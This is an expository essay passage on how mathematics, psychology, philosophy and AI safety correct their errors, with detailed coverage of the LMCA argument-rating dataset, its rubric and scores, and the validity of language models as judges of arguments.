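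This process depended on people's interest. De Millo and colleagues cite an estimate that mathematicians published 200,000 theorems a year, and say that most were ignored. The process could also get stuck, as it did when an American and a Japanese group announced contradictory results about the same topological object. They exchanged proofs, but nobody could find a mistake in either. A third group's proof later supported the Americans.

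De Millo and colleagues predicted that formal verification of computer programs would fail because verifications were too long and tedious to read. Nobody could discuss them, simplify them or connect them with other ideas, so people would have to believe them blindly or not at all.

### What Lean has changed

As of late 2026, many mathematicians trust a proof more if a computer has checked it. On 4 December, OpenAI released a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Its AI had constructed an "exotic" sphere, a space that matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. Only one of the two proofs had been checked by computer, in Lean. Morrison (2026), who had helped develop the mathematics behind the other proof, joked in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* that without a Lean proof it might be "nonsense", and invited people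 to help write one.

Lean checks every step, so it would have rejected Kempe's argument at the point where the two swaps interfere. Its checking also doesn't depend on anyone finding the theorem interesting. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 AI-generated papers, about 45 per cent of which came with Lean code. It later retracted three because of a sign error, and Kevin Buzzard notes on Xena that none of the three had Lean code. Lean has had a bug of the kind that can let a false proof through, but people can also check important results with other programs.

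Checking has also become much faster. Grigori Perelman proved the original, three-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, in three compressed papers totalling fewer than 70 pages. Several groups then filled in the details, one of them in a book of more than 500 pages. FrenzyMath's *Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) reports that mathematicians and AI agents turned the book's version of the proof into Lean code, mostly within half a month. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes turning a larger work, an algebraic geometry reference of roughly 7,500 pages, into some 16 million lines of code.

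Mathematicians who are not programmers can use the same tools. Taylor (2026) says in *Lean for the working mathematician* that about ten hours of classes were enough for him to check that AI had formalised his papers correctly. A long paper in his field may have five or six separate parts that all have to fit together at the end. Verifying parts along the way lets him take bigger risks with the rest.

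As with the Hodge conjecture, people still have to decide whether the formal definitions are right. The company Axiom has also formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all the difficult ones. He thinks the best evidence that they are correct is that Axiom's system proved the theorem with them. This is reasonable, because a mistaken definition would probably have made the theorem false.

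Readers also need to know which result Lean checked. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), the Lean proof covers a single exotic sphere. That is enough to refute the conjecture, but OpenAI also claims in its papers that there are infinitely many.

A correct proof can also be of little use. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalise a famous result about packing spheres. A team of mathematicians already working on it found it easier to throw the company's code away and start again, with AI's help, than to clean it up. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations for fluid flow, came with a Lean proof that leaves little doubt it is right, but Avigad and colleagues call the written version mostly incomprehensible.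 They prefer OpenAI's work on the unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry, because other mathematicians understood and built on it. *A Modern Reorganization of Mathematics* (Dong, Guan and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point by quoting William Thurston, who urged mathematicians in 1994 to communicate their ways of thinking as well as their theorems and proofs.

So De Millo and colleagues were wrong, at least about mathematics, that confidence in a proof has to come from people discussing it, but they were right that people can do little with a proof they can't read. Mathematicians no longer need years of discussion to find out whether a formal theorem is true, though they still need it to decide which theorems matter and which concepts are worth having.

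### When correction is slow

Psychologists had journals, referees and experiments long before 2015, but they seldom repeated one another's studies. Journals preferred new and positive findings, and a researcher could try several analyses and report the one that gave a positive result. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, published its attempts to repeat 100 studies from three leading journals. Statistically significant results were found in 97 per cent of the original studies and 36 per cent of the repeats. A failed replication doesn't prove the original was wrong, because the new study may have differed in some important way or been unlucky, but bad luck can't plausibly explain so many failures.

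Many psychologists responded by using larger samples and by writing down their hypotheses and analyses before collecting data. Some journals began to offer registered reports, which they accept based on the study plan, before anyone knows the results. In 2021 Anne Scheel and colleagues found that 44 per cent of psychology's registered reports supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96 per cent of ordinary articles. Researchers may use registered reports more often for ideas they doubt, which would explain part of the difference. Even so, the difference suggests that many negative results had been missing from ordinary journals.

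Checking also discourages cheating. The philosopher David Hull argued that scientists report their results honestly because they would otherwise lose their reputations. But this threat is weak if nobody is likely to check their work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites research showing that replication attempts are rare and that contradicted results persist in the literature. It took twelve years to discredit Andrew Wakefield's 1998 claim that the MMR vaccine was linked to autism.

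Physicists tested their ideas more often, but they still needed decades to give up the aether. If light and the earth both moved through the aether, a beam sent along the earth's path should take slightly longer than one sent across it. Strevens explains that Michelson and Morley expected a shift of only a few hundred nanometres, so they worked in a basement and floated the apparatus on mercury to protect it from vibration. They detected no motion through the aether in 1887, but physicists disagreed about why until Einstein published a theory in 1905 that didn't need an aether. A poll of physicists in 1880 would have produced a confident wrong answer, even though their field had excellent methods. A field's long record of correcting itself is therefore only moderate evidence that its members' current beliefs are true.

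### Passing a test and winning approval

A psychologist's result can fail to replicate and a mathematician's proof can fail to compile, even if their colleagues admire the work. In some other fields, people succeed only by impressing one another. If they also hire and publish people who argue like them, as philosophers may, the field will increasingly agree, whether or not the arguments are sound.

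*AI Safety Isn't So Unique*, an essay about automating research, warns that researchers can lead one another into ever more esoteric and useless problems. It also argues that evaluation is hard in every science. Experienced researchers often misjudge a new paper, and the only foolproof way to judge it is to wait and see what comes of it. Even in machine learning, where benchmarks give quick results, a researcher can choose one that makes her method look good. The real test is whether other people use the method or build on it.

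That seems right for methods and tools, but later use is a good test of an idea only if the use can fail. Engineers who rely on a false equation may see a bridge collapse, and a mathematician who relies on a false theorem may derive a contradiction. But a philosopher can build on a false theory for her whole career without anything going visibly wrong, and her students can build on her work, so their citations would show that the theory was influential without showing that it was true.

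Most fields rely on both testing and approval by colleagues. Mathematicians use proof to establish that a result is true, but whether it counts as interesting depends on what their colleagues think. In psychology, an experiment can show that an effect is real while psychologists still argue about how to explain it. So it makes more sense to ask whether something other than approval could overturn a particular claim than to ask whether the whole field is scientific.

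### Why philosophers converge so little

In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014), David Chalmers accepts that philosophers make progress and asks why they don't make more. He measures progress by how far they have come to agree on true answers to the big questions, compared with mathematicians and natural scientists. Of the 23 problems David Hilbert listed for mathematics in 1900, mathematicians had clearly solved about ten and partly solved seven, by Chalmers's count. Philosophers haven't reached general agreement on any of the questions in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), and have come close on almost none. Lack of effort doesn't explain this, since *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) notes that professional philosophers' output has grown over the long term without bringing convergence on the big questions.

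Chalmers's initial explanation is that philosophers can usually reject a premise and still hold a reasonable position. Mathematicians and scientists reach surprising conclusions from axioms and observations that hardly anyone disputes, but philosophers rarely do. A philosopher who dislikes Singer's conclusion about famine relief can insist that distance matters morally, and her colleagues won't think her incompetent. Experiments and formal methods don't remove the problem, because philosophers need a further premise to connect the results to their question. For example, a neuroscientist might show that brain activity begins before people are aware of deciding to move. To conclude that they don't act freely, one must also assume that free action requires the conscious decision to come first, and philosophers disagree about that.

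Strevens's imaginary physicist could also save her theory by supposing that glass has invisible holes, but this assumption had consequences that she and her opponent could measure. A philosopher who denies a premise often takes on only a slightly odd commitment. Chalmers thinks philosophical arguments therefore tend to lead to more sophisticated disagreement. For instance, some utilitarians have responded to counterexamples with a two-level theory, which says that people should usually follow ordinary moral rules because this has the best results.

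Chalmers agrees with much of what optimists say about other kinds of progress. Philosophers have drawn new distinctions, thought of new views and found out which positions depend on which others. They have also refuted specific claims, such as the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. Chalmers endorses Timothy Williamson's remark that philosophers knew much more in 2004 than in 1964. Most of this knowledge is about smaller questions, but it helps anyone judging an argument check whether it repeats a known mistake.

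Another reply is that philosophers get no credit for the questions they have passed on to science. Physics, psychology and economics all grew out of philosophy, so the questions that remain are the ones nobody has learned to answer. Chalmers says this might explain the lack of convergence but doesn't refute it. He also thinks too few of the big questions of 1809 or 1909 have moved to other fields to close the gap with the hard sciences. When a question does move, it is usually because somebody has found a way to test the answers, so philosophers' judgement of untested arguments needn't have improved.

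Slow convergence doesn't prove that philosophers are bad judges. *Epistemic progress despite systematic disagreement* distinguishes pessimism about the field's progress from pessimism about its members' reliability. Chalmers likewise thinks a good argument can give someone knowledge of its conclusion even if equally able colleagues reject it.

### What philosophy and AI safety strategy lack

Philosophers satisfy much of Longino's list. They have many venues for criticism, a strong tradition of answering objections and clear public standards for logic, though not for weighing intuitions. Rival schools can survive for centuries, so the field rarely loses an alternative too early, but its main weakness is in getting rid of bad ones. Strevens's rule would exclude most of what philosophers argue about, and Lean could check a philosopher's deductions but not her premises. Philosophy should therefore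 be good at exposing assumptions and much worse at finding out which are true.

Experiments can inform more of AI safety strategy, the question of which research and policies would prevent very capable AI systems from causing a catastrophe. *AI Safety Isn’t So Unique* argues that only the last step, judging whether research makes a catastrophe less likely, is unusually hard. Researchers can check whether a paper is technically correct, whether a tool works under given assumptions about the danger, and whether other people build on it. One of its examples is a paper on AI control, an approach that aims to keep AI systems safe even if they have dangerous goals. That paper clearly started a new line of research, but the effect of that research on the risk of catastrophe is hard to judge.

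Bowkis and colleagues also think the final judgement is the hard part, but they worry about it more. Physicists could be wrong about the aether for decades without doing much harm. A developer who wrongly concludes that a powerful AI system is safe may release it, and it could cause catastrophic harm before anyone notices the mistake. The field therefore can't rely on trial and error to correct its most serious mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues add that most alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, could be wrong at any given moment without anyone being able to tell. Both views can be right, because a field may correct its everyday mistakes well and still never test its most important conclusion.

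AI safety researchers could make more of their assumptions testable by agreeing in advance on which near-term results would count against them, as the forecasters did with their cruxes about AI. They could also ask critics who reject the field's main assumptions to review its plans, and respond to the criticism in public. Funders could pay a few groups to pursue approaches that most of the field thinks are mistaken. If Zollman's models are a guide, this matters most in a small field whose members read the same forums, because everyone can accept a persuasive early argument before anyone has seriously tried the alternative.

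## How closely do language models match expert ratings of arguments?

There is no reference answer for how good an objection to utilitarianism is, but researchers can ask several experts to rate it and then see how closely a language model's rating matches theirs. Cooper and colleagues built LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), a dataset of rated arguments, for this purpose. Each item consists of a position, which can be a short claim or a whole blog post, and a critique of it. The experts rate only the critique.

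In September 2025 the dataset had 951 critiques of 442 positions, on subjects such as ethics, decision theory, politics and AI safety. Language models wrote about half of the critiques. The researchers chose some critiques because their best model judges disagreed about them, and others because those judges had rated them too highly, so the dataset contains more hard cases for models than a random sample would. By August 2026 Emery Cooper and colleagues had enlarged it to 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings. Cooper rated all but 16 of the critiques, so the dataset mostly records one person's judgement, with other people's ratings as a check.

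### The rubric

Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven scales. The two most important are centrality, which is how much weaker the position would be if the claims the critique attacks were false, and strength, which is how far the critique refutes those claims. Their product measures how far the critique refutes the position as a whole.

Suppose a position is that Z is 75 per cent likely, because X and Y are independent, each is 50 per cent likely, and either would establish Z. If X were false, Z would be only 50 per cent likely, a third less, so a critique that attacks only X has a centrality of about 1/3. If the critique makes X half as likely as before, its strength is 0.5. Centrality times strength is 1/6, and the probability of Z does fall by a sixth, from 75 to 62.5 per cent.

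The other scales are:

- correctness, the share of the critique that is true
- clarity, or whether a careful reader can work out exactly what it means
- dead weight, the share that contributes nothing to the argument
- single issue, or whether the critique sticks to one point
- overall quality, which starts from centrality times strength and goes up or down for things like insight, errors and padding.

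Because the overall rating starts from a product of scores, a critique that misses the point gets a low rating even if it is clear and accurate, which a linear formula couldn't guarantee.

Several of the rubric's rules stop raters from rewarding empty objections. Appeals to authority score zero, so "most philosophers think dualism is false" doesn't count as an objection to dualism. A complaint that a position doesn't justify its claims also scores zero, unless the critic says which claims and why. But ratings still depend partly on the rater's own opinions. If she can't verify a claim, she has to estimate how likely it is to be true. If a critique appeals to an intuition, she has to combine her own reaction with a guess about the average person's.

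### A bad objection that looks good

One position, the argument about Aunt Dahlia, is an attempt to derive a moral "ought" from two facts about her beliefs. In the first critique, the objection is that the first premise, that she believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because the premise is only about what she believes, and someone who thinks morality is nonsense could accept it. Three experts gave this critique overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05. They gave 0.95, 1 and 1 to another critique, which correctly places the hidden moral assumption in the second premise, that all her beliefs are true.

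Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 gave the first critique 0.9. The model wrote that the premise describes a belief, but still concluded that it contained a hidden moral claim. Cooper and colleagues describe this as a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches the wrong conclusion without much thought. The mistake is easy to make because attempts to derive an "ought" from an "is" usually do contain a hidden "ought", so a reader has to check this particular premise to see that the objection fails.

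### Scoring the models

Cooper and colleagues mainly measure whether a model ranks critiques of the same position in the same order as the expert. Suppose the expert rates two critiques hᵢ and hⱼ, with hᵢ higher. The model's error on that pair is

- 0 if it ranks them in the same order
- hᵢ − hⱼ if it ranks them in the opposite order
- (hᵢ − hⱼ)/2 if it rates them equally.

The researchers average these errors over the pairs for each position, and then over positions. Based on Emery Cooper's ratings, a model that preferred the bad critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument to the good one would have an error of 1. If it reversed two critiques that she had rated 0.45 and 0.43, its error would be only 0.02, which makes sense because such a small difference may be noise.

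The mean squared error, a more familiar measure, would have rewarded models for keeping their ratings close to the average. The average overall rating is a bit over 0.3, and a program that gave every critique this rating would have had a lower error than all but a few of the leading models.

| Judge (2025) | Ranking error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 |
| o3-pro | 0.083 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 |
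| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.158 |
| Random ratings | 0.173 |

Random ratings get half of the pairs wrong, so a judge that got every pair wrong would have twice their error, or about 0.346. GPT-5's error was 23 per cent of that, which means it got about 23 per cent of the comparisons wrong when large differences count for more than small ones. The margins of error were about 0.02, so the order of the top three means little.

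Better models were generally better judges of arguments. This wasn't guaranteed, because companies also train models to please users and avoid controversy, and Cooper and colleagues had worried that this training might make them worse at questioning widely accepted ideas.

Extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before it answers, barely helped. The researchers compared ten pairs of models with and without it. It reduced the error in six pairs, increased it in three and made no difference in one, and most of the changes were small. Their best guess is that companies train this kind of reasoning mostly on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, and that the skill doesn't carry over to philosophy. The basic prompt also told every model to think step by step, so the test compared some reasoning with more reasoning. In a small later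 test that compared reasoning with none, Claude Opus 4.8's error was 0.050 when it reasoned first and 0.065 when it gave a rating straight away.

### How far the experts agreed

To find out how reliable the human ratings were, Cooper and colleagues had four people rate the same 52 critiques of 19 positions. A fifth person rated the first 43 and a sixth the first 23. At first, nobody saw anyone else's ratings. They then discussed the ratings for seven to eight hours over two meetings, and continued in writing. They were told to change a rating because of an argument, not merely because others disagreed.

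The researchers measured how far each set of ratings was from the average of everyone's final ratings. This distance combines the differences on the rubric's scales, and the overall rating counts for half.

| Ratings | Distance from final average |
|---|---|
| Individual raters before discussion | 0.081 to 0.127 |
| Emery Cooper's first ratings | 0.123 |
| Emery Cooper's ratings after double-checking alone | 0.077 |
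| Individual raters after discussion | 0.058 to 0.069 |
| GPT-5 | 0.169 |

Most large disagreements had fairly mundane causes. Raters had understood a position or critique differently, or disagreed about how much detail a critique needs to count as a refutation. They often disagreed about correctness only because someone had misjudged what share of the claims was true. Some disagreements were more substantive, such as whether a line of argument basically worked. By the end, hardly any two raters differed by more than 0.3 on a critique. They largely agreed about the strength of one critique although they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was true.

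Three disagreements stayed large. One was about interpretation, and each side continued to find the other's reading implausible.

Raters also disagreed about a critique that relies on an intuition. The position was that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only active interference by others can do that. In the critique's example, one person was born without legs, and another lost theirs to a government that removes some babies' legs at birth. According to the critique, it would be odd to call only the second person unfree to walk. Emery Cooper gave this critique 0.35 overall, while the other three raters gave it between 0.70 and 0.78.

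The last was about whether a position already accounted for an objection. The position was that the state should make every district match the country's ethnic proportions, by moving households if necessary. The critique was that people have a right to choose where they live. Perhaps anyone who proposes forced relocation already knows that it restricts people's choices, in which case the critique adds little. Or perhaps the proposal leaves out the most important objection to it. The overall ratings ranged from 0.13 to 0.70.

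The last two cases show how a rater's own views can affect her verdict on an argument. Cooper and colleagues say that differences of intuition caused much less disagreement than differences of interpretation, though they acknowledge this might change with other raters. The example about legs also shows the risk of relying on one main rater. She was the outlier there, and if nobody else had rated that critique, her view would have been the standard for judging the models.

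### What the experts' agreement shows

The effect of double-checking is perhaps the most useful result for people who judge arguments. Just by rechecking her own ratings, Emery Cooper closed 70 to 85 per cent of the gap between her initial agreement with the others and the agreement the group reached after its long discussion. This suggests that much of her initial disagreement came from oversights rather than a different philosophical outlook. Participants in Trouche and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, hardly improved when they had to justify their answers. But they were solving quick puzzles online, whereas Cooper had a detailed rubric and took her time.

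She could also consult the best model judges' ratings while double-checking. She felt these helped little compared with rereading, but people are often wrong about what influenced them, and the test can't separate the effect of the ratings from that of rereading. If the ratings did influence her, they would look a bit closer to the human standard than they otherwise would.

The discussion itself is weaker evidence, because people who talk for seven hours usually end up agreeing more, whether or not they have become more accurate. The instruction to respond only to arguments should have helped, but nobody can check how well the raters followed it. The raters were also colleagues with similar interests, and several had helped to create the dataset, so they may share assumptions that discussion among themselves would not reveal. Their convergence is good evidence that their ratings are reliable,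 but only modest evidence that they are valid. A stronger test would use raters from rival schools of thought, like the theists and atheists whom De Cruz asked about arguments for God.

The comparison with GPT-5 also favours the humans, because their own ratings are included in the group average. If one of four raters never changes her mind and is a distance d from the average of the other three, she is only ¾d from the average of all four. For her, a distance of 0.127 from the group average would mean a distance of 0.169 from the average of the other three, the same as GPT-5's distance. The correction is smaller for a rater who moved towards the others, and we don't know how far each rater moved.

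A fairer comparison uses Emery Cooper's first ratings as the standard, since neither her colleagues nor GPT-5 contributed to them.

| Colleague | Critiques | Colleague's distance from her ratings | GPT-5's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

Her colleagues' ratings were 22 to 33 per cent closer to hers than GPT-5's were. So in 2025 the best model still matched an expert less well than other experts did, even when those experts didn't have the advantage of being part of the average. But these colleagues had worked with her on the dataset, so outside experts might have matched her less well.

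### How high could a model score?

Researchers now usually report a model's LMCA score as the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Even a perfect judge wouldn't score 100, because human ratings contain errors. According to the research group Epoch AI, the dataset's creators estimate that the best achievable score is about 85, based on how closely the raters agreed with each other.

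In the textbook model of reliability, a ceiling of 0.85 means that the human ratings have a reliability of 0.85², or about 0.72. This is much higher than the roughly 0.3 that is realistic for a single reviewer of a scientific paper. The detailed rubric probably helps, and a short critique is easier to assess than a paper. But LMCA also contains many obviously bad critiques, which makes agreement easier.

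The ceiling also doesn't measure errors the experts share. If all the raters overrated a certain kind of objection, a model could reach 85 only by overrating it too.

Models can also score well without judging the quality of a critique. Cooper and colleagues warn that the long critiques they wrote are almost always strong, whereas model-written ones are disproportionately weak. A judge that had only learned to recognise the researchers' writing style could therefore get a good score. The researchers hid the source of each critique from the raters, but admit that model-written critiques were often easy to recognise.

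### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

In August 2026 Cooper and colleagues combined LMCA with two other tests into the Conceptual Reasoning Index. LMCA counts for 60 per cent of the index, and the other two for 20 per cent each.

The first of these, ACCoRD, tests whether a model's opinions are consistent. Suppose one copy of a model gives a 30 per cent chance that some AI system is conscious, and another copy gives a 40 per cent chance that one is conscious and can suffer. These answers can't both be right, because a conjunction is never more likely than one of its parts. The researchers had models generate almost 14,000 constraints of various kinds, and the index uses the 567 that they checked themselves. A model that violates many of these constraints is clearly reasoning badly, but satisfying them is weaker evidence of good reasoning, because consistent opinions can still be wrong.

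The other test, DTBench, is about decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally. It focuses on situations where an agent's choice is evidence of what similar agents will do, or where someone can predict the choice. In Newcomb's problem, for example, someone can take either a closed box alone or that box and a second one containing a small sum. A very accurate predictor has put a fortune in the closed box only if it expected her to leave the second one. Philosophers still disagree about what she should do.

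DTBench deals with this disagreement by separating questions that have objectively correct answers from questions about a model's attitudes, such as what it recommends in Newcomb's problem. Epoch AI reports that the score is based on the 407 questions with correct answers and leaves out the 130 attitude questions. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) includes samples from a similar set. One of the attitude questions is whether someone should cooperate with an exact copy of herself if each would gain by betraying the other.

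Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the index, 73.6 out of 100. Since LMCA's ceiling is about 85 and the other two tests can be answered almost perfectly, the ceiling for the whole index is about 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100, or 91. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 98 per cent of the questions on DTBench right, so most of the room for improvement is in judging arguments and staying consistent. Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, and by extending that line the researchers loosely estimated that models would start to approach LMCA's ceiling in about August 2027.

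These scores date from 10 August 2026, and stronger models have appeared since. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra led the October index of general ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026). They probably judge arguments better than Opus 5, since general ability and LMCA scores have mostly risen together. But the relationship isn't perfect. Fable 5 did better than Opus 5 on many other tests but worse on this index.

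### Training a model to judge arguments

A fairly small number of expert ratings can make a model a much better judge. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, researchers further trained Qwen 3.6-27B, a mid-sized model from Alibaba, on LMCA. The experts had explained few of their ratings in writing, so the researchers trained the model to output a single digit from 0 to 9 without reasoning first. They then averaged the ten digits, weighting each by the probability the model gave it.

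They repeated this with five different splits of the critiques into training and test sets. Each time, the trained model did better than the original on critiques it hadn't seen, and it closed about half of the gap between the original model and Claude Opus 4.8. On one split, they also trained the model for longer, on only 262 critiques. This reduced the ranking error to 0.053, compared with 0.111 for the original model and 0.076 after the shorter training.

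Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques, as the results for one test set show. Experts rated all of these critiques 0.1 or lower.

| Bad critiques in the test set | Original model's average rating | Original model rated 0.9 or higher | Trained model rated 0.9 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 written by models | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| 42 written by people | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

The fluent, confident style of model-written text may have inflated the original model's ratings, much as it impresses human readers. But the dataset also includes some model-written critiques chosen because other model judges overrated them, and this selection would produce the same pattern. The original model also rated the bad human-written critiques far too highly, so style can't be the whole problem.

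To test whether the trained model had only learned to mark down a certain style, the researchers had the critiques reworded and translated into Mandarin. The trained model kept its advantage on the reworded critiques, and its ratings hardly changed. On the Mandarin versions, it at first did worse than the original model in two of the five cases. After the longer training, its error in Mandarin was 0.055, almost as low as in English, compared with 0.098 for the original model.

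So the model didn't just memorise phrases that the experts or the models often use. It could still be using other cues that translation preserves, such as a critique's length or how many points it makes. A good test would be to ruin an argument by changing one word, such as swapping "first" for "second" in the critique of Aunt Dahlia's premises, and see whether the rating drops sharply.

As in Goldberg's bootstrapping, the trained model might become a better judge than the expert it imitates, because it could learn her standards without her occasional oversights. LMCA makes it possible to test this because it includes both her first and her revised ratings. If a model trained only on her first ratings came closer to her revised ratings than those first ratings are, it would have corrected some of her mistakes. Matching her still wouldn't guarantee that the model is right, because it would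 reproduce any mistake she makes consistently.

### Judging debate speeches

Philosophical critiques are a narrow test, and most people argue less carefully. In *Debatable Intelligence* (2025), Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues tested 23 models on 631 debate speeches of about 600 words each. IBM had collected the speeches for an earlier project on automated debating. Expert debaters wrote 152 of them, and computer systems produced the rest, some by combining arguments written by people. Fifteen people had rated each speech from 1 to 5 as an opening speech for its side.

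Some models agreed with individual human raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another, and one, Qwen-72B, agreed with them more. That may be because Qwen-72B was more consistent than the raters, not because it judged arguments better. When two people are compared, as with peer reviewers, both people's random errors lower their agreement, whereas a perfectly consistent model adds no random error. Such a model could still share any bias the raters have in common.

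The stronger models ranked the speeches much as people did but gave lower scores, especially to computer-generated speeches. Qwen-72B gave the human experts' speeches about 4 on average, as people did, but it gave speeches by GPT-2, an early language model, about 1.5, almost two points less than people did. So a model can be good at choosing the better of two speeches and still misjudge whether either is good enough.

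The researchers then had a newer model, GPT-4.1, write 152 speeches. Five of the best model judges all rated these more highly than the human experts' speeches. Models may favour their own writing, but some of these judges came from other companies, so that can't fully explain the result. The speeches may have been better, but no people rated them, and a shared preference for the style of modern language models would produce the same scores. Such a preference is a reasonable worry because the original Qwen model overrated bad critiques written by models.

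### Questions on which people disagree

Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, studied what model judges do when people are divided. They collected roughly 900 questions with two defensible answers. Examples include whether there are parallel universes and whether doctors should paralyse one patient to save four others from paralysis. Where they had data on people's answers, they generally kept only questions on which no more than 70 per cent of people agreed.

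The study tested five models in three roles. In the first, a model answered a question directly and could say that both sides were debatable, which it often did. In the second, it judged two answers of up to 100 words that argued for opposite sides, and could declare a tie. In another version of this role, it scored each answer separately. In the third, two copies of a model debated the question and another copy decided who had won. The models took sides much more often as judges and debaters than when they answered directly.

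Radharapu and colleagues see this as a failure to reflect human disagreement. That criticism seems too harsh when applied to the judges. If two people argue about parallel universes and one argues much better, a good judge should say so, even if she has no idea whether parallel universes exist. The models seem to have responded partly to how well the answers argued their case, because they became extremely neutral when the researchers replaced the answers with a bare "yes" and "no".

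The debate results are more worrying, because the judges tended to keep their initial view of the question whichever models were debating. This suggests that they were judging the conclusion as well as the arguments, as people with belief bias do. Researchers could test for this by having a skilled writer make the strongest possible case and a deliberately weak case for each side. The judge would see a strong case for one side against a weak case for the other, and then the reverse. If it prefers the same conclusion both times, it is responding to the conclusion rather than the quality of the arguments.

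### When models agree with one another

Models often agree with one another much more than with experts, so agreement among several models doesn't show that their ratings match expert ratings. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) had 12 models judge replies to hateful messages. OLMo 2 32B was the closest to the experts overall. When it compared replies to the same message, its agreement with the experts was only 0.107 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the level expected by chance. Its average agreement with the other 11 models was 0.390. The difference was smaller when models scored replies one at a time (0.056 with experts and 0.118 with other models), partly because many models gave every reply the same score.

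The models may share a bias, which is at least as plausible as their being right and the experts wrong. Many models learn from similar texts, and some learn from one another's output. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026) found that leading models often agreed strongly when judging debates, partly because some belonged to the same family. Accuracy estimates based on the models' consensus didn't reliably match the competition's official scores. Ten model judges may therefore provide far fewer than ten independent opinions, so a unanimous verdict from them can be much weaker evidence than it looks.

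## What should machine feedback be compared with?

Researchers usually validate a model judge by measuring how well it agrees with people, which looks like better evidence than agreement between models. For example, *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests AI systems for undesirable behaviour, had six people and a model judge decide whether responses broke particular rules. The judge agreed with the people at a kappa of 0.71, within 0.05 of the people's agreement with one another. This check is sensible only if the people are usually right.

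### When the worse model wins

Suppose a person and a model both rate some arguments. Call the true quality of an argument T, and put T and both sets of ratings on scales with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Then

human rating = vₕT + eₕ

model rating = vₘT + eₘ

Here vₕ and vₘ are the two validities, meaning each judge's correlation with T, and the errors eₕ and eₘ are whatever is left over. The errors are uncorrelated with T, so their variances are 1 − vₕ² and 1 − vₘ². Multiplying the two ratings and averaging gives the correlation between them:

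agreement = vₕ × vₘ + c × √(1 − vₕ²) × √(1 − vₘ²)

where c is the correlation between the two judges' errors. If the errors are independent, c is zero and agreement is simply the product of the validities.

Suppose the person's validity is 0.6. Model A has a validity of 0.8 and makes independent errors, so its agreement with her is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. Model B has a validity of 0.5 but shares much of her bias, so its errors correlate with hers at 0.58. Its agreement with her is 0.30 + 0.58 × 0.80 × 0.87, or about 0.70. A researcher who picked the model that agreed best with her would pick model B, even though it is less valid. Model B would agree with her more than model A does whenever its errors correlated with hers above about 0.26.

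A perfect model would agree with her at only 0.6, so model B's agreement of 0.70 shows that it shares some of her errors. A researcher can notice this only if he knows how good her judgement is, and in a low-validity domain he usually doesn't know that.

Averaging the judgements of more raters wouldn't remove a bias they all share. The rater's errors have a variance of 0.64. If 0.40 of this comes from shared bias and the rest is random, the error variance of the average can't fall below 0.40, however many raters are added.

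| | Validity | Agreement with one rater | Agreement with the average of very many raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Model B | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

As with peer reviewers, averaging leaves the shared bias in place, so model B's lead even gets slightly larger.

### Which people, and which model?

A model's agreement with "humans" can depend almost entirely on which humans the researcher asks. SummEval, a dataset that researchers often use to test model judges, has ratings from three experts and five crowdworkers (people paid to do small online tasks) for 1,600 summaries of news articles. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) found that one model's ratings correlated at 0.55 with the experts' average ratings and at 0.04 with the crowdworkers'.

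Each crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so they weren't answering at random. But their ratings hardly depended on which system had written a summary, and the experts could predict them no better than the model could. Both groups' averages were reliable, so a researcher who corrected only for random error would have found nothing wrong with either. Narayanan doesn't claim that the experts were right. The experts could also agree more easily, because they could see their colleagues' first scores before giving their final ones.

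Human raters and models may not be answering the same question. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at how three teams used SummEval to test models as judges of fluency. One team gave the model the human raters' definition of fluency, with some irrelevant additions. Another wrote its own definition, and the third gave none.

The choice of model judge matters too, especially when the judge and the model it grades come from the same company. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, took 50 medical conversations and deleted the second half of the user's last message. A safe reply would then admit that information was missing or ask for it. Four models replied to each conversation, and the same four judged all the replies. The table shows how often each model gave an overconfident reply.

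| Model | According to GPT-5.5 | According to the three judges from other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14% | 30% |
| Grok 4.3 | 16% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28% | 33% |

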